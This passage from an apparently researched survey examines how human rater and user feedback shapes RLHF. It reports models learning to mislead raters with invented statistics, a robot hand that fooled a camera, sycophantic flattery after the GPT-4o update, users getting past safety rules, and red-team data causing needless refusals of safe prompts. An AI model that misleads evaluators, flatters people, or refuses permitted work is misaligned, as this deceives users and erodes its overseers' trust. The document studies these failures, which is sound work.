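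The raters described what had persuaded them. On the reading task, the trained model invented statistics, picked misleading quotations from the passage, and kept its argument consistent, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. On the programming task, wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote. These programs also had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them harder to read and relied more on their tests. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, since the student raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds on average compared with 540.

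Later work casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage. The policy received only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases was too little to determine the answer. Training could therefore hardly reward correct arguments, though it could still reward persuasive ones. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

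Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes, one of the three, with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the reward model's scores rising while accuracy fell. When they restored the shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but again the scores did not rise as accuracy fell. They did not repeat the study with human raters. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only whether this experiment shows a model learning to mislead under ordinary training.

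The original study is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but its measurements of the raters are still valid. Experienced readers who had three minutes to judge a well-argued wrong answer approved it about two times in three. Even before the model's RLHF training, they misjudged more than 40% of the answers on a question with two options. A short trial would have shown that the task was unsuitable for raters with so little time.

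The results also suggest repeating such a trial during training. Raters who can spot an early model's clumsy mistakes may miss those of a more fluent one, so their accuracy at the start of a project can overstate their accuracy later.

### Facts hidden from the rater

Giving raters more time does not help if they cannot see the relevant fact. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example in which people watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clip where it looked closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters had judged the picture correctly, but it did not show depth. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene that made distances easy to estimate.

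Before collecting labels, a developer can check whether raters will have enough information to tell a good response from a bad one. A summary that leaves out the main finding may look complete to someone who doesn't have the original document, and a program that fails on large inputs looks correct to someone who tries only small ones. In such cases even a careful rater can't distinguish the good response from the bad one, and the policy earns the same reward for both. The developer has to show raters the missing information, as OpenAI did, or avoid asking them about that aspect of quality.

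### Length, confidence and agreement with the user

When checking is hard, people rely on signs that often accompany quality. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured the effect of one such sign, a confident tone. They instructed several language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers, who couldn't see those instructions, marked which kinds of error each answer contained, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

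The crowd workers missed factual errors in ordinary answers, but they missed more in confident answers and fewer in cautious ones. They thought the cautious answers contained more errors than the ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer. A separate group of workers, who rated overall quality from 1 to 5, gave much more weight to whether the model had refused to answer than to whether its facts were right. Confidence and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68, which doesn't prove a bias by itself, since good answers may deserve a confident tone. But the missed errors show that tone affected the workers' judgment.

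Length can mislead in a similar way. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website, learned to write longer answers of lower quality. Long answers also take longer to check, which makes the shortage of time worse. Length is easy to measure, so a developer can include pairs in the trial where the shorter response is correct and see how often raters choose it.

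Agreement with the user is harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those features, and it was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters were also more likely to choose a truthful response.

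No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, which the policy can gain on any prompt where the user expresses an opinion. Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgments. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored a response that agreed with the user's mistake above a helpful correction 45% of the time.

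*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), separated cases where agreement was appropriate from cases where the user needed correcting. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 14.5 points when the user had made a correct factual claim, but only 3.4 when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships. Much of the apparent preference for flattery was therefore a reasonable preference for confirming correct claims.

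The margin also depends on whom the developer asks and how. For those invalid claims, it was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, a project that recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, it was −2.3 points, meaning raters slightly favoured the less agreeable response. The datasets also contain different conversations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instructions. An AI grader assessed the claims and responses. It had matched the majority view of three researchers on 92% of test examples.

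Raters can reasonably prefer responses that agree with a user who is right, but if users are right in most of the conversations, the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. A developer can guard against this by including enough prompts in which the user is wrong and the raters can tell.

### Experts, more time and narrower questions

Expert raters can make up for missing knowledge, but only on items their expertise covers. Practice at the task also helps. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of crowd workers after several rounds of fact-checking, the pool's unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. None of these studies trained one model on expert labels and another on crowd labels, so they cannot show how much a finished model gains from the extra cost of experts.

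Extra time helps only if raters have a way to use it. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers had nearly an hour and still missed bugs in libraries they did not know. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items covering facts, reasoning, bias, unsafe actions by AI agents and other subjects. Spending much longer did not reliably make people more accurate. Time is more likely to matter in tasks like the reading one, where the answer is in a passage that raters could not finish.

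Narrower questions give raters less to check. Jain and colleagues asked about one sentence at a time because trusted answers were easier to obtain for sentences than for whole responses. But other qualities of a response can still influence how raters answer a narrow question. Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers some answers that belonged to a different prompt, and told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong, even though the mismatch had not changed the facts in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence each rating. They suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained raters as a partial remedy.

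Developers could go further and ask raters only easy questions. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, lists this among current proposals but says it is unlikely to be practical at scale. The reward model would also have to extrapolate to hard questions, where a policy's plausible mistakes are easiest to miss.

### Letting raters say they cannot tell

A "cannot tell" button removes guesses from the data. Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs, are right 95% of the time on half of them, and guess on the rest. If they must always choose, 27.5% of the labels are wrong. If they skip the pairs they would have guessed on, 500 labels remain, and only 5% are wrong. If all the pairs test the same preference, the value of a label is proportional to $(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong, so the 500 labels together are worth about twice as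 much as the original 1,000.

An "unsure" option works only if raters feel free to use it. Wen and colleagues paid their programming raters $9 for a correct judgment made with complete confidence, $1 for a wrong one made with the same confidence, and $2 for "unsure". A rater with no idea of the answer would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting doubt. The researchers chose these payments to discourage raters from answering "unsure", and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities. Jain and colleagues offered a "Can't confidently assess" option, but asked people to avoid it and counted it as a wrong answer, so their results don't show how well it would work if raters could use it freely.

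The option also does nothing about raters who are wrong and sure of it. A rater who has never heard of a drug will press the button, but one who misremembers the dose will not. The developer can also use the responses to decide which items to send to experts, by looking for the kinds of items on which raters often press the button.

### Help from AI critics and assistants

Language models can now check many responses faster than people can, and several developers have tried showing raters what the models find. At OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to point out problems in code. Reviewers who used it wrote more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

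They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had already marked "flawless", most of which was not code. Whenever the critic flagged a problem, a person looked at the answer again with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

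The comparison shows that raters had passed hundreds of answers that a second reviewer, with the critic's help, judged seriously flawed. It does not show that critiques make raters four times as observant. The 24% comes only from answers that the critic had flagged, which probably contained more errors to begin with, and some reviewers may have accepted problems that the critic had made up. McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected ratings, and they warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases that make training worse.

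Tests from 2025 and 2026 measured what happens when the assistant is wrong, and their results support part of that warning. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant and showed different groups of raters different parts of its work on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Search results and selected quotations raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the assistant was right but misled them when it was wrong, so overall they did no better than without help.

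Shi and colleagues tested two other ways to help raters. In one, raters chose among three candidate answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each with a short justification. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and suggested answers for the parts it was confident about.

| What raters saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
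| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 points | +2.5 points, possibly chance |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence (Jain and colleagues) | about +13 points | a clear fall |
| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Subtasks with suggested answers (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |

The overall effect depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right on a fraction $a$ of items, and help adds $g$ points to raters' accuracy on those and takes away $l$ points on the others, the net change is

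$$\Delta = a\,g - (1-a)\,l$$

Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, so its help lowered overall accuracy from 62.5% to 61.7%. To break even, it would have had to be right about 69% of the time. Gemini's subtasks raised overall accuracy by two points, to 64.5%, but the share of Gemini's own mistakes that raters got right fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have called the method a success.

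For training, that loss may matter more than the gain, because a wrong suggestion can lead many raters to make the same mistake when their errors would otherwise have been scattered. Unaided raters correctly judged detailed plans for unsafe actions by an AI agent 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for raters given the two kinds of help. Shi and colleagues did not run a randomised experiment, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

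Offering alternatives did not prevent the problem. Shi and colleagues showed Sonnet's three candidates in random order and hid its confidence. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters on a test about deception picked the right one only 11% of the time. For future work, they suggest, among other things, recording the rater's own judgment before showing any advice. Jain and colleagues' results support showing evidence without a verdict, but the benefit may not last. Once their raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the version with verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than they were when working alone.

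AI can also help choose which items people judge. On the 280 sentences where Jain and colleagues' assistant was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority view of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters were given quotations. Shi and colleagues tried similar rules in 260 combinations of task, model and method. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, but the rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of people alone and the AI alone. A rule based on the AI's confidence can work only where the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and it doesn't send people the items that the AI gets wrong confidently.

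## Using feedback from users

Users know what they wanted, and those who follow a model's advice or run its code find out whether it works. But most users never press a feedback button, and those who do usually press it soon after reading an answer, before they have tried it.

### What users' reactions measure

A thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart is explicit feedback, because the user means it as a judgment. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer interprets as a judgment, such as a complaint in the next message or a return visit the next day. Each of these reactions can have more than one cause.

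| Reaction | What it may show | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | The answer pleased the user | A friendly goodbye, or agreement with the user's opinion |
| Thumbs-down | The answer disappointed the user | A correct but unwelcome answer, or a justified refusal |
| Follow-up message | The user noticed an error or a gap | A mistaken user, or a new idea |
| Request for a rewrite | The text does not suit the user's purpose | A vague first request |
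| Continued use | The user expects more useful answers | Habit, attachment, or a problem that is still unsolved |

Explicit feedback is scarce. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that users of Meta's chatbot attached a heart to about 0.1% of its messages. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. A developer who relied on hearts would learn little about the chatbot's answers to tax questions, for example.

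When so few people respond, a change in who responds can look like a change in quality. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 answers satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 5% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the developer receives 90 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 64%. Now suppose a new version has a warmer tone, and 2% of satisfied users press thumbs-up. Approval rises to 78%, although no more users are satisfied.

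Implicit feedback is much more common. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. The labels covered praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it, and asking for missing information. For example, a request to label the y-axis of a plot implies that the first plot was incomplete. Later in the conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

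Finding this feedback automatically is harder. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to identify the feedback in the same conversations, the model found 36% of it, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Current models would probably do better, but people also have to guess sometimes. A user who writes "make it shorter" may be correcting a bad answer or adding a requirement they had forgotten to mention.

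Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the Chatbot Arena conversations, many of these prompts came from users who were trying to get past a model's safety rules and thanked it when it complied. A developer would not want to train on this praise, even though the users were satisfied.

Continued use seems closer to what a developer cares about, and it is related to how often users press the feedback buttons. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a ten-percentage-point higher share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and people who like a product may both press more hearts and come back more often.

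### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback contributing to a bad release is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it happened.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

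A simple version of the arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose a response's total reward is

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{primary}} + w \, r_{\text{user}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on user feedback. An honest answer scores 0.5 points higher than a flattering one on the primary reward, but the flattering answer scores 2 points higher on the user reward. With $w$ at 0.1, the honest answer wins by 0.3 points. With $w$ at 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.1. Nothing about the primary reward has changed, and it still ranks the two answers correctly. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account does not include the real weights.

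OpenAI then tested the updated model with offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but no test in its release process measured it.

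OpenAI decided to release the update because the numbers were good, despite the testers' unease. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

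The A/B test was a poor check on this mistake. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that learned to please users would probably do well on all of these, so the test could show that the training had worked as intended but not whether the goal was sound.

The thumbs reward's contribution is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and stressed that each change had looked beneficial on its own. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and so probably amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. It did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward.

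OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a release over problems with honesty, reliability or personality even if the A/B results were good. It also planned to take hands-on testing more seriously, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and publish known limitations with each update.

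### When users approve of worse answers

Experiments since then have compared people's ratings with other measures of an assistant's value. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

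In the real conflicts, people who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants rated the quality of approving replies 9% to 15% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice.

In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think the approving reply was wrong. But nobody checked who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the chatbot's approval. The experiments also had no neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism rather than enjoyment of approval.

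Stanford University's (2026) account of the study says that users apparently could not tell when the AI was being overly agreeable. One reason may be that the models seldom told people outright that they were right. When asked about a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, one model replied in measured, academic language that the deception seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Asking users to report flattery would miss cases like this.

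In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of an assistant, all using GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, told two to be agreeable to different degrees, and gave the last no special instructions. They then asked factual questions and repeatedly pushed back on the answers. The version told to be accurate ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable one. On questions without pushback, all four were about equally accurate.

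Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 for the most accurate version and 4.41 for the version without instructions. Trust was also lower for the most accurate version, at 3.73 compared with 4.26. In a separate experiment, 198 people each revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

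Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but satisfaction in discussions of opinion, so their results do not show that people prefer wrong answers. They also could not separate agreement from tone, so a warmer assistant might be able to disagree without losing approval. The version without instructions was already fairly agreeable, and the more agreeable versions did not get significantly better ratings, so users may penalise disagreement without rewarding extra flattery.

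An assistant can also lose approval by asking more of its users. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 workers each write two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half of the workers used a version that asked who the reader was, what the brief should achieve, and which arguments and structure to use before it drafted anything. A language model graded all the briefs and scored this group's 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale. People who graded a sample of 107 briefs found a larger advantage of 0.44 points.

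The workers who had answered the questions nevertheless rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, and felt less in control. Their first brief took about 28 minutes instead of 16, so the lower ratings may have fairly reflected the time spent, even though they were a poor guide to the quality of the work. They also wrote slightly better second briefs, when nobody was asked the extra questions. A rating given after the first brief could not reflect that benefit.

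*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations. It used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, along with conversations that users had rated, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Exchanges with a moderate or severe risk of this received more thumbs-up than average. But approval was well below average when users had already acted on advice about personal or moral choices. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and one said, "I should have listened to my own intuition".

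Regret was much rarer among users who had come to believe conspiracy theories with the chatbot's encouragement. Most still held the belief, even though some had lost money or relationships by acting on it. Waiting before asking for a rating can therefore help when the consequences reveal the mistake, but not when the user's false belief also shapes how they interpret those consequences.

### What users catch that paid raters miss

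Replacing users with paid raters has its own risks. Han and colleagues argue that raters follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from users'. A rater may approve a letter to a landlord because it is polite and clear, while the tenant can see that it gets the history of the dispute wrong. A programmer can run code and see it crash, but a rater without the same computer and files could not.

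Developers can also learn from user feedback what people use a product for. Paid raters judge only the prompts a developer gives them, so the developer cannot learn from their ratings that those prompts are out of date. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus.

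In the same episode, rewarding the model based on user feedback had probably helped to cause the problem, but users' complaints after the release helped to reveal it. OpenAI's offline tests and small A/B test had missed the problem, but two days of monitoring, which included user feedback, convinced the company that the update had failed.

Developers could also use past reactions to spot an unpopular update before releasing it. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a response would get a heart, then ran it on responses from ten versions of Meta's chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The average estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts when real users tried those versions. But the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and the researchers warn that it would mostly measure a positive tone if used alone.

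### Using feedback as an alarm

A developer can use feedback to flag answers for human review or as a reward that changes the model directly. The difference is largest when the user is wrong. If someone gives a thumbs-down to a correct answer about a drug dose, a reviewer loses a few minutes checking the dose, but if the thumbs-down goes straight into training, the model is trained to treat the correct answer as a bad one.

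To check a user's complaint, a reviewer needs the conversation, any sources the answer relied on, and enough knowledge to judge the answer. Once the reviewer confirms a mistake, the developer can turn it into a preference pair with a trusted label, or into a test for the next version. The developer can also track complaints by subject and model version. A sudden rise in thumbs-down on programming questions after an update deserves attention even if many of the complaints are unfair.

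Complaints alone will not reveal mistakes that please people, so a sharp rise in praise should also prompt a review. If an update doubles the number of heart reactions in conversations about relationships, someone should read a sample of those conversations, without knowing which version wrote each answer, before the company counts the increase as progress.

Direct training on reactions has a mixed record. In an early study, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages that people had sent to BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta. They trained separate programs to predict different user reactions. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the researchers used one program at a time to choose among them.

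| How the program chose a reply | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies | Net preference over the original chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, no program | 17% | 9% | – |
| Most likely to get any answer | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1 point |
| Most likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words | 8.5% | 6% | +9.5 points |

The program that looked for any answer may have favoured provocative replies because people tend to answer them. A team that counted messages would have rated an argument as highly as a good conversation. BlenderBot was far weaker than current chatbots, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest, but developers still have to choose which signal to use.

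Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is more useful than just knowing that someone complained. They asked GPT-4o-mini to replace answers that users had criticised, either using the user's complaint or working from the original request alone. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. With data from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised Vicuna's score on a set of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 and Mistral's from 5.77 to 6.32. On a harder set of longer requests, it lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8.

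The researchers suggest that the longer requests were already clear and complete. A model that has learned from complaints to guess at unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely. They also tried the simplest approach, which encourages answers that users praised and discourages those they criticised. It helped Mistral in some tests but made Vicuna worse on the harder requests. A complaint may identify a real problem with one answer but still be a poor guide to answering other people's questions.

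### Limiting the weight of user feedback

A team that uses reactions as a reward has to decide how much weight to give them. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. For all three, the weight was 0.7 on helpfulness, as judged by a reward model trained on expert raters' choices, and 0.3 on safety. Real users then sent each version at least a million prompts.

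| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. When hearts had the highest weight in training, it sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user had not finished. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. The 28% gain in hearts is only 28 more per 100,000 messages, and a team would have to decide whether that justifies a 16% loss in the helpfulness score.

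The reward for hearts also penalised justified refusals, because few people send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Filtering such cases out of the data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts. The researchers preferred the weight of 0.1, which had little effect on helpfulness and did not produce the repeated goodbyes.

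A small weight does not fully protect the primary reward, because a policy under strong optimisation pressure may find responses with extremely high user scores. A developer can prevent this by also limiting the user score itself. If $r_{\text{user}}$ must lie between 0 and 1, user feedback can never reverse a gap on the primary reward larger than the weight $w$. With $w$ at 0.1, an answer that is 0.5 points better on the primary reward always gets the higher total reward, whatever the user scores are. As another safeguard, Han and colleagues suggest that future work reward predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

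Both safeguards depend on the primary reward ranking answers correctly. If the paid raters behind it also favoured agreement with the user, both rewards would train the model to agree, and the limit would only slow this. A team can check for this problem by training models with several different reward weights and comparing them on questions with trusted answers, including some where the user states a false belief.

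### Hearing from users who stay silent

To find out what users who don't leave feedback think, a team can sample at random from all conversations and ask those users a specific question, such as whether the answer solved their problem. It can also have qualified reviewers check the same answers. Comparing the users' responses with the reviewers' findings shows how often users are satisfied with wrong answers or dissatisfied with right ones.

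A random sample also helps a developer interpret thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the earlier example, 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users responded. A developer who knows those rates can count each thumbs-up as 100 satisfied users and each thumbs-down as 20 dissatisfied ones. The 90 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down then represent 9,000 and 1,000 people, which gives the true satisfaction rate of 90%. The developer can't work out the response rates from the clicks alone, and the rates may change with each new version of the model, so the developer has to keep sampling.

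People who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it, which brings back part of the original problem. Reviewers can reduce this by checking a random sample of conversations from users who did not reply but have agreed to let the company read them. They will not know everything the user wanted, but they can catch a false statement that the user believed.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some aspects of an answer can only be judged reliably later. A team can ask a user the next day whether a repair held, or check after a month whether a programmer has kept the code. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that users' judgments can reverse over time, since approval was low among users who had acted on an AI's advice.

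*RLHS* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for waiting. It models a person who chooses between two responses after seeing the next $N$ steps of each one's consequences. As $N$ grows, the person's judgments come arbitrarily close to those of someone who could see all the consequences. In ordinary RLHF, $N$ is zero. To avoid the wait, the paper proposes showing the person simulated consequences, but a simulator that shares the model's mistake could show a wrong remedy working.

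Real delayed outcomes are slow to collect and hard to attribute. A user who leaves after a month may have read hundreds of answers, and nobody can tell which one made them leave. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from individual responses than hearts. Teams will usually learn more from an outcome that can be traced to a single answer, such as whether a customer had to contact support again about the same fault.

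Feedback collected later can still reward flattery. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that approved of their behaviour. A team that measured only return visits could therefore reward the flattery it was trying to avoid. For advice about a quarrel, it would be better to ask a month later whether the two people are speaking again, though that also depends on much besides the chatbot.

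## Using judgments from red-teamers

Unlike users, who hope for good answers, red-teamers try to elicit bad ones, and they often judge for themselves whether they succeeded. Some over-report harm by calling harmless answers harmful, and others under-report it because they do not recognise harmful answers. In theory, training on over-reports makes a model refuse reasonable requests and training on under-reports leaves harmful behaviour in place, but there is little direct evidence for either effect.

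### From an attack to a preference pair

Ganguli and colleagues published 38,961 red-teaming attempts by 324 crowd workers, about eight times as many conversations as an earlier public collection, Bot Adversarial Dialogues. At each turn, workers saw two responses, which doubled the chances of catching bad behaviour, and chose the more harmful one. Each choice produced a preference pair for training a harmlessness model, a reward model that gives harmful responses low scores.

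Suppose a red-teamer asks how a lock works, and one response explains while the other refuses. A red-teamer who wrongly thinks the explanation is dangerous will mark it as more harmful, which raises the refusal's score. If 60% of red-teamers make this mistake, the refusal scores 0.41 points higher under the Bradley-Terry formula, and the policy learns to refuse. Or suppose one response gives accurate instructions for something dangerous in dry technical language, and the other is rude but contains no useful information. A red-teamer who marks the rude response as more harmful raises the dangerous one's score.

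Each choice is also relative, so the label does not show whether both responses were harmful or neither was. The success rating at the end of a conversation is absolute, but it does not identify which response caused the harm.

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, on average more than 600 each, so one prolific worker's misunderstanding could affect over 1% of the dataset. Ganguli and colleagues' main results held after they adjusted for this imbalance, but those results concerned which models were hardest to attack, not whether the labels were right.

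### Red-team data and needless refusal

Anthropic's early models did become too cautious. Bai and colleagues found that, at one stage, many of their models gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever users expressed any displeasure. They blamed the design of the task, not mistaken labels. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and it is easy to learn. And because workers always continued from the more harmful response, the models never learned to give more sophisticated replies later in such a conversation, which might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it.

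*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, similarly explains that asking workers only about harmlessness had probably produced a lot of data that favoured evasive answers. On this account, the labels could all have been correct, because a refusal usually is the less harmful response. When Anthropic tested its later models, it told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent of two equally harmless responses.

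In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 conversations from this data that workers had chosen as less harmful. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. In another 44.5%, the model failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

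The researchers then trained three small, older models, chosen because they had not had extensive safety training. They trained each model once on Anthropic's helpfulness data alone and once with the red-team data added.

| Model | Safe prompts refused, without and with red-team data | Unsafe prompts refused, without and with red-team data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% → 34% | 0.1% → 61% |
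| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% → 16% | 1.4% → 44% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% → 26% | 1.0% → 63% |

Some of the needless refusals depended on which group the prompt mentioned. The GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words for some groups, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appeared more often in the red-team data than in the helpfulness data. When Chehbouni and colleagues removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms, needless refusals fell from 34% to 23% in GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% in OPT, but did not fall in Pythia.

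This is direct evidence that adding red-team data can cause needless refusal. It does not show that mistaken labels were the cause, because the experiment changed the whole dataset. Testing that would require correcting only the over-reports, retraining the model and comparing the two versions.

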